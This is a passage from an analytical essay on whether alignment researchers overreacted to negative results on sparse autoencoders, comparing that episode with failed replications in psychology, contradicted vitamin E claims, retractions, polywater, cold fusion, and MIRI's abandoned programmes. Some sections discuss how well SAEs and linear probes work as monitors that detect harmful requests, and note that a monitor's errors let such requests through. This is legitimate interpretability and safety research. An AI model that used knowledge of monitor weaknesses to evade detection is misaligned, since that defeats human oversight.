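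One of these baselines is less random than it sounds. Each latent's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, as in one of the models tested, almost every concept is nearly perpendicular to a random starting direction, so the latents had room to learn a good deal. The result still counts against the scores, because they hardly distinguish this limited learning from full training.

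In another audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that many of the scores in SAEBench, the field's standard set of tests, are also too noisy to guide improvements. One test measures whether removing the latents for one concept leaves related concepts unaffected. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE at one common setting, the standard deviation was 23 percent of the average score. At another setting, scores on this test got worse as an SAE received more training.

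Chanin then trained four similar SAE designs, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true directions. Two more are versions of the 113-dataset probing test that Kantamneni and colleagues had used to question whether SAEs are useful. The most reliable practical test for building better SAEs therefore comes from a study whose results were mostly negative.

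Averages can also mislead. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that most evaluations weight all latents equally, although some contribute far more than others. In the median SAE they examined, the ten most frequently active latents produced 7.8 percent of all latent activity on an input, and in some SAEs they produced more than 30 percent. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents that contributed most were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. If the ten most active latents in an SAE with 10,000 were unreadable, 99.9 percent of its latents could be readable and a third of its activity on a typical text could still be unexplained.

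SAEs also did worse than a simple method in a test of controlling the language in which a model answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that adding a difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the model's own activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. They caution that the two versions acted on different layers of the model, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

Two further papers question whether SAE latents are the right units for interpretability. Bhalla (2026) argues in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that researchers should look for groups of latents that together trace a geometric shape, because a single direction may be only a piece of a concept. Arora, Wu and colleagues go back to ordinary neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and report that those in one part of the model are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.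 If neurons are good enough for tracing a model's computations, researchers could avoid the expense of training an SAE.

These papers are good evidence that the doubts of March 2025 persist. But most of the people who raise them want to repair SAEs, or at least measure them properly. Chanin calls SAEs "a core interpretability tool", and Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, calls them the standard way to break down a model's representations but criticises how researchers evaluate SAEs.

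### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that SAEs may be worse than other tools at acting on concepts a researcher can already name, such as harmful intent, but argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A researcher must know what she wants to find before training a linear probe, whereas an SAE's latents can suggest what to look for.

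Proposed uses of sparse autoencoders include auditing AI systems for safety and fairness, and generating hypotheses in the social and health sciences. Many of the defects found in 2026 matter less in these uses. A researcher who looks through a hundred latents and finds ninety meaningless has wasted some time, but she can test the other ten by other means. Mistakes matter more when she relies on a latent to detect dangerous requests, because each mistake may let one through.

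DeepMind's team had conceded part of this from the start. In the exchange that Marks copied from X after the March post, a team member wrote that finding "unknown unknowns" was still promising. But the team had hoped SAEs would do much more, representing concepts crisply and perhaps breaking down a model's activations completely. Peng and colleagues therefore defend a weaker claim than the one that attracted many people to SAEs.

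Testing even this claim requires comparing SAEs with simpler tools. SAEs can reveal flaws in a dataset, for example, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without them. An SAE's suggestions are useful only if they are better than those of a language model that reads the same texts, or take fewer resources to produce. Researchers can measure this, for instance by hiding a known flaw in a dataset and counting how often each method finds it, but doing so is harder than measuring a classifier's accuracy.

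The division between discovering and acting also has exceptions on the acting side. *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal, 2026) uses latents from openly available SAEs to index documents for search. The resulting system consistently beat similar systems that index documents by words from a vocabulary, across languages and on unfamiliar subjects. The latents only have to be active on both a query and the documents that answer it, so nobody has to discover a concept or even understand what the latents stand for.

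Lamsiyah and colleagues give advice similar to that of Peng and colleagues, but with more conditions. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for a known target, and first trying a direction in the original activations for controlling a model's output. They think an SAE is more attractive if the same dictionary can serve many questions, so that the resources it requires are spread across them, or if it has been shown to be more precise or use fewer resources on the task.

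### The claim of an overcorrection

Garriga-Alonso calls alignment researchers' turn against SAEs "an overcorrection". He writes that mechanistic interpretability researchers were very excited about SAEs in 2024, and that people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should work on something else. SAEs had not helped at all in his own research, but he discounts that experience because he had worked on small networks that people could analyse by hand.

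The news seems to have become exaggerated as it spread. He recalls that DeepMind's team was stopping work on SAEs and turning to probes, but the team had lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research only. If a sympathetic specialist remembered the decision as a complete exit, less interested readers probably did too. People who then concluded that SAEs do not work were claiming more than either the experiments or the decision supported.

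His positive case is less convincing. He argues that breaking a model's activity into concepts is the only way to understand it fully, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. That would make a successful method valuable, but it is little evidence of whether SAEs will succeed. Sharkey's group has also moved to breaking down weights, which suggests that there is more than one route to understanding a model.

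He is more convincing when he argues that incomplete SAEs can still be useful. By his estimate, they explain only about 80 percent of the variation in a model's activations. Researchers who trace a model's computations can keep the missing part as a separate error term. If $x$ is the real activation and $\hat{x}$ the SAE's reconstruction, they change a latent in $\hat{x}$ and then add back $x - \hat{x}$, so that the rest of the activation stays the same. If the error term strongly affects an answer, they know the SAE has missed something important.

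Whether researchers overcorrected by leaving SAE research depends on what they stopped believing. The evidence since March 2025 supports no longer expecting SAEs to make better monitors than linear probes. It gives much less support for abandoning SAEs entirely, because few of the tests examined their use for discovery.

### Falling opinion in one community and growing use in others

The use of SAEs spread to audio and search while at least some alignment researchers lost interest. The explanations for a sudden exit make different predictions about this pattern. Alignment researchers did not all abandon SAEs, however. Anthropic, among the largest employers in alignment, still uses them, and the number of safety and alignment studies in the survey rose from six to nine. The best evidence of a change in opinion is Garriga-Alonso's conversations, which come from one person's acquaintances.

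If people are weighing the public evidence, their reactions should depend on what they want from SAEs. Suppose an observer gives equal probability to three possibilities: SAEs are good both at acting on known concepts and at discovery, they are good only at discovery, or they are good at neither. Four independent negative results about known concepts, each with accuracy 0.7, multiply the weight of the first possibility by 0.034 and leave the other two weights unchanged. The probability that SAEs are good at acting on known concepts falls from 33 percent to under 2 percent, while the probability that they are good at discovery falls only from 67 to 51 percent. Someone who wants to monitor a model for known concepts should therefore stop working on SAEs, while someone who wants to explore an unfamiliar model may reasonably continue, even if both have read the same papers and neither has copied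 anyone.

A reversed cascade would also look local, because people can copy only the choices they see. Readers of alignment forums would turn against SAEs together, while audio researchers who never saw the announcement would carry on. Good news should then bring the alignment researchers back fairly easily. There has since been good news, such as the improved steering results of Jørgensen and Hansen, but also bad news from Korznikov and colleagues, so we can learn little from the absence of a general return.

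If researchers were deferring to a leader, whether they left SAE research would depend on whom they trusted. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the earlier popularity of SAEs to Neel Nanda's charisma and the many young researchers Nanda mentored, and he places the turning point at the DeepMind post that Nanda co-wrote. Nanda's judgement could therefore have helped both to bring people into the field and to send them away. People who followed Anthropic's work more closely would have had less reason to leave. Garriga-Alonso's recollection fits this explanation, but testing it would require a record of who left and when.

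The pursuit of credit could explain the spread of SAE research even if nobody's beliefs about SAEs changed. Once SAEs are familiar and free to download, a researcher can apply them to a new kind of model and have a publishable result fairly quickly. This could account for the jump from one to eleven studies of speech and multimodal models. The same jump could also occur if SAEs worked well on those models, or if newcomers were copying the earlier enthusiasm for SAEs on text without having seen the later doubts.

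The methods that newcomers compare SAEs with can help to separate these possibilities. A group that adopts SAEs because others did, rather than to find out whether they work, has little reason to test them against a simpler method. Formal's search system passed such a test against systems that index words, on the task it was built for. DeepMind's result on harmful prompts has almost no bearing on whether SAEs were a good choice for that task.

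## How other research topics responded to bad news

SAE research kept growing after a widely read setback, which seems normal. Bad news about a published result usually reduces interest in it only modestly, even when the news is much stronger than the small public signal that breaks a cascade in the standard model. Some topics collapse within two or three years, but the famous examples differ from SAE research in important ways.

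### Failed replications in psychology

*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) followed four psychological effects that large groups of laboratories had failed to reproduce. One was ego depletion, the claim that using self-control temporarily reduces it. Another was facial feedback, the claim that people's facial expressions change how they feel. The other two concerned the effects of seeing money and of seeing a flag.

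The evidence against these effects was strong. The 1998 experiment behind ego depletion had 67 participants and found an effect of 2.05 standard deviations. Twenty-three laboratories later ran a computer-based version with 2,141 participants and found an effect of 0.04 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). By a rough calculation from that interval, this result is about 45 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is a small one of 0.2, which makes it equivalent to a public signal of accuracy 0.98.

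Hardwicke and colleagues compared citations of each original paper with citations of everything else from the same journal and year. The 1998 ego-depletion paper received 191 citations in 2015, the year before the replication, and 199 in 2019. Citations of the facial-feedback paper fell from 56 to 41 over the same years, while those of its comparison group kept rising. The other papers received too few citations to show a clear pattern.

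Because people can cite a paper to criticise it, the researchers also read 604 of the citing articles. The share that cited the facial-feedback paper favourably fell from 88 to 78 percent. The share for ego depletion fell only from 79 to 77 percent.

Many of these authors may not have known about the replication, and a topic can easily stay popular despite a strong result against it if most researchers working on the topic never read that result. In 2019, only 18 percent of the sampled articles that cited the 1998 ego-depletion paper also cited the replication.

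But some authors who knew about a replication were not persuaded. Of the 127 articles that cited both an original study and its replication, 60 still cited the original favourably, and 29 of those offered no defence of it. Authors who did defend an original study mostly argued that the replication had used a different method or different conditions. This can be a good argument. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the computer-based task would show no effect even if ego depletion were real. Then the replication result is only about three times as likely without the effect as with it, which reduces its accuracy from 0.98 to 0.76.

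Hardwicke and colleagues chose prominent cases, so larger samples are a better guide to what usually happens. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) studied 98 articles published in selective psychology journals in 2008, which other researchers tried to replicate in 2015. The articles that failed to replicate lost 5 to 9 percent of their citations relative to those that replicated, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles citing the original studies also cited the replication attempt.

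Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, examined 228 papers that had failed to replicate and found a clearer effect. Citations fell by 14 percent on average, and the loss grew over time. The two findings may not conflict, since a study of 98 articles could easily miss a drop of that size. Even by the larger estimate, the typical paper still receives about six of every seven citations it would have received otherwise.

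### Contradicted claims in medicine

In 1993, two large observational studies reported that people who took vitamin E had about a 40 percent lower risk of heart attacks and similar events. The HOPE trial, published in January 2000, randomly assigned people to take vitamin E and found a relative risk of 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.16, which rules out a benefit anywhere near 40 percent.

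Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, tracked how later articles cited the two 1993 studies. They read every third citing article from 1997, every second one from 2001 and all of those from 2005. Their main finding was that half of the citing articles in 2005 were still favourable to vitamin E. The percentages give an incomplete picture, however, because far fewer people were citing the studies by then. Scaling up the samples gives these estimates:

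| | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing articles | 168 | 122 | 59 |
| Share favourable to vitamin E | 77% | 57% | 50% |
| Favourable articles | 123 | 64 | 28 |
| Unfavourable articles | 3 | 16 | 19 |

The number of favourable articles fell by about three quarters in eight years. Age explains some of this, since most papers receive fewer citations as they get older. By 2006, all the articles from the same journal and year had lost 45 percent of their 1997 citation rate, while the two vitamin E studies had lost 80 percent. Vitamin E lost most of its support, but slowly, and the extra decline only became clear in 2002, two years after the trial.

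The odds of being favourable were about 20 times lower for articles that mentioned the HOPE trial than for the 1997 articles, while later articles that left out the trial showed no clear change from 1997. Learning of the trial may have changed people's minds, but believers in vitamin E may also have chosen not to mention it. The odds of a favourable citation were 12 times lower in general medical journals than in specialist ones. Tatsioni and colleagues suggest that specialists kept citing the 1993 studies to support their own lines of research.

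Tatsioni and colleagues found a similar pattern for beta-carotene, which researchers once hoped would prevent cancer. Large trials published between 1994 and 1996 found no benefit, and two of them found more lung cancer among people who took it. The most-cited article in favour of beta-carotene had averaged about 43 citations a year since 1981, but received only 17 in 2006. Of the 16 citing articles from that year that the team could obtain, ten were still favourable, and nine of those did not mention any of the contradicting trials.

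Samples like these exaggerate how many researchers kept their old beliefs. Someone who has given up on vitamin E has little reason to cite the 1993 studies, so those who still cite them are disproportionately believers. When Tatsioni and colleagues instead sampled 29 articles from 2005 that cited the HOPE trial, only six were favourable to vitamin E.

### Retractions and the research around them

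Replications and trials test a particular claim, but a retraction can also be mild bad news for other papers on the same topic, so it is closer to the small public signal in the cascade model. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 1,100 retractions. They looked at papers on similar topics that were published before the retraction and that nobody had a separate reason to doubt. According to Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?*, they compared these papers with articles published just before and after them in the same journals.

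The related papers had a lasting 5 to 10 percent drop in citations. The drop was larger if the retracted paper involved fraud or misconduct than if it contained an honest mistake. New articles and funding in these fields also declined.

An average drop of this size could mean that most fields lost a little or that a few lost nearly everything. But if no field gained citations from a retraction, fields that lost everything can account for at most about a tenth of the citations. By comparison, in the binary model at $p = 0.7$, a contrary public signal as accurate as a private one reverses a herd about a third of the time. So most of these fields were probably not in fragile cascades, unless a typical retraction is too weak a signal about neighbouring work to break one. The comparison is rough because people may keep citing old papers after they stop working on a topic.

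The losses can also occur without a change in beliefs. In the 2012 working paper *Retractions*, Azoulay and colleagues thought scientists were probably avoiding the affected fields to protect their own reputations, though they could not rule out that the scientists had learned something about the fields' weaknesses.

### Polywater and cold fusion

Polywater was a supposed new form of water that Soviet scientists described in 1962. Cold fusion was the supposed fusion of hydrogen atoms at room temperature, which Fleischmann and Pons announced in 1989. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted publications on both topics year by year:

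| | Polywater (peak in 1970) | Cold fusion (peak in 1990) |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the peak | 55 | 246 |
| Peak year | 132 | 320 |
| One year later | 129 | 177 |
| Two years later | 56 | 96 |
| Three years later | 13 | 96 |
| Four years later | 5 | 65 |
| Five years later | 0 | 54 |

Publications on polywater fell by 90 percent within three years of the peak and ended in 1974. Publications on cold fusion fell by 70 percent in two years, but then declined much more slowly. Twenty still appeared in 2001, and some researchers continued the work under new names such as "low energy nuclear reactions".

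Good news started the polywater boom. Between 1962 and 1968, 55 publications on polywater appeared, most of them in 1967 and 1968. In 1969 an American group reported that it had confirmed the Soviet discovery, and as many publications appeared that year as in the previous seven combined.

It is harder to say how much bad news it took to end either topic. Ackermann does not assess the evidence for or against the claims, though he treats both as cases where other scientists failed to confirm the original discovery. John and Fritsche (2013) write that the cold fusion claim proved false within a few years. If so, the evidence against it was eventually very strong, and the topic's collapse does not show that a little bad news would have been enough. The counts also don't separate supportive papers from critical ones, so some of the papers at the peak may have reported failed attempts to reproduce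 the effect.

Research on polywater and research on cold fusion each depended on a single phenomenon being real. If polywater does not exist, nobody has a reason to measure its density or look for uses. SAEs do exist, and one that fails at detecting harmful prompts can still help somebody explore a dataset. It might therefore take several negative results about different uses to damage SAE research as much as one decisive failure to reproduce polywater could damage polywater research.

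Researchers could also leave these topics easily. In Ackermann's data, no subject area accounted for more than about 40 percent of the journal articles on either topic, and the number of authors rose and fell with the number of publications. Many authors probably came from established fields and could return to them. A doctoral student who has spent three years on SAEs would find it harder to leave.

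Bauer argues in *'Pathological Science' is not Scientific Misconduct* that these researchers need not have been careless, because their research practices were not clearly different from those in revolutionary science. If he is right, a more careful field would not be safe either, and researchers in a booming topic cannot tell from the way they work whether it will end like polywater.

### Two decisions at MIRI

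The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on AI alignment since about 2003. In 2017 it began a programme to look for foundations for AI other than the usual machine-learning methods, hoping they would make AI easier to align. It kept most of this research private. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), MIRI's executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

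In the announcement, Soares reported that progress had been too slow, given how soon he thought very capable AI might arrive, but he included no experiment or proof that others could check. He did not know whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. A year earlier, MIRI had described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. One would expect this if doubts had built up in private until the leaders acted on them.

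Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme and others moved to new projects. MIRI did not say how many did each. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, so it stayed about the same size while its main research topic changed. The programme's work was mostly secret, so few outsiders could have joined it and then followed MIRI in leaving.

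MIRI continued to support the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, according to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, but did not make it the main focus again. In 2023 it prioritised policy and public communication, partly because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time.

MIRI's statement was bad news for all technical alignment research, and it came from one of the field's oldest organisations. One commenter predicted that it would dissuade people from doing such work, but SAE research grew quickly in 2024. MIRI's leaders had been publicly pessimistic about most alignment proposals since at least 2020, so readers learned little from their latest statement. Suppose such pessimists would have made the statement 90 percent of the time if technical alignment were hopeless and 80 percent of the time if it were not. The statement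 is then equivalent to a public signal of accuracy 0.53, which is too weak to break even a standard cascade at $p = 0.7$.

In 2024, MIRI left another research topic, agent foundations, which develops mathematical theories of how minds reason and make decisions. MIRI (2024) announced in June that it would part ways with its Agent Foundations team at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that the work would produce significant results soon enough, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI praised the team's work and reported no new result against its theories.

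The researchers did not give up the topic when they lost their employer. MIRI expected them to continue independently. Abram Demski, a team member, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been without a job for a little over a month. He and Scott Garrabrant later joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution, which works on automating alignment research. Jeremy Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the group will continue in the spirit of the old MIRI team and plans to hire more people.

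Gillen largely agrees with MIRI's reason for leaving. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and he considers delaying its arrival a higher priority in general. He still sees value in continuing the research and hopes AI tools will speed it up. So two groups with similar beliefs made opposite choices, and an observer could not have inferred from MIRI's exit that the theory had failed.

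A team can also disappear because of trouble at its employer. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, about a year after creating it to solve the alignment problem within four years. Its co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already left. According to MIRI, Leike complained that the team was short of computing power and that the company gave too little attention to safety. Neither complaint is evidence against the team's methods.

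### Strength of the news and speed of the decline

The outcomes in the table are not strictly comparable. A citation to an old paper may be a passing remark, while a new publication on cold fusion usually represents some work on the topic.

| Topic | The bad news | Strength | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion | Failed replication in 23 laboratories | Very strong, if the new task was a fair test | Citations of the 1998 paper barely changed in four years |
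| Facial feedback | Failed replication in 17 laboratories | Very strong, if it was a fair test | Citations down 27 percent in four years |
| Vitamin E and heart disease | A large randomised trial, then others | Very strong | Citations down 80 percent in nine years, compared with 45 percent for similar articles |
| Research near a retracted paper | One retraction | Usually weak | Citations 5 to 10 percent lower |
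| Polywater | Failure to confirm the discovery | Hard to judge from the counts | Publications down 90 percent in three years |
| Cold fusion | Failure to confirm the discovery | Strong within a few years | Publications down 70 percent in two years, then a slow decline |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Its leaders lost hope | Hard for outsiders to judge | It immediately stopped being the main focus |
| Agent foundations at MIRI | Its leaders thought it too slow | No new evidence against the theory | The team left at once, and some members later regrouped |

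Strong evidence against a topic did not reliably cause a fast decline. Ego depletion kept its citations after a failed replication with 2,141 participants, whereas MIRI's leaders gave up a programme without publishing any result against it. One reason is that MIRI's leaders could decide for the whole organisation, while each psychologist had to hear about the replication and accept it before they would stop citing the earlier work.

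Who delivers the news also matters. In experiments described in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, readers' belief in a finding dropped sharply when its own authors acknowledged that new data had invalidated it. Supporters of the original ego-depletion and facial-feedback studies disputed the replications instead. Google DeepMind's announcement about SAEs was closer to an acknowledgement, because the team had helped develop the method. This could help explain why some alignment researchers reacted so strongly to experiments that were much less decisive than the HOPE trial.

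### Which cases people remember

These examples are not a random sample of research topics that received bad news. Ackermann chose polywater and cold fusion because they were already known as failures. Topics that fade slowly rarely become famous, and there may be no single event for a historian to write about. *Psychology, replication & beyond* argues that psychologists mostly abandon hypotheses because they lose interest, and hardly ever because of one decisive negative result.

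Suppose 1,000 topics receive bad news and ten collapse. If people remember nine of the collapses but only one in a hundred of the other topics, they will remember about ten topics that survived or declined slowly. Collapse will then seem to follow bad news almost half the time, although it follows only one time in a hundred.

Studying only the topics that collapsed can also make small public signals seem powerful, even if hundreds of similar signals had no effect. After a collapse, people look for the bad news that came just before it. If the topic had survived, they would probably have forgotten that news.

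Two studies largely avoid this problem because they selected papers without regard to what happened to them afterwards. Von Hippel chose papers that had received a replication attempt, and Azoulay and colleagues chose papers related to a retracted one. Both found that citations fell by 10 percent or less on average. But they measured citations of individual papers, and a topic can shrink while its best-known papers remain popular.

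The alignment cases are also biased towards groups that explain their decisions in public, as MIRI and Google DeepMind did. Most groups that leave a topic don't. Public explanations may be more common when a decision is abrupt or an organisation is prominent, so these cases could make exits from alignment topics look more sudden than they usually are. To include topics whose decline has been forgotten, a fairer test would start with every topic that reached, say, 20 forum posts in a year, find the first serious negative result about each, and count the posts over the next three years.
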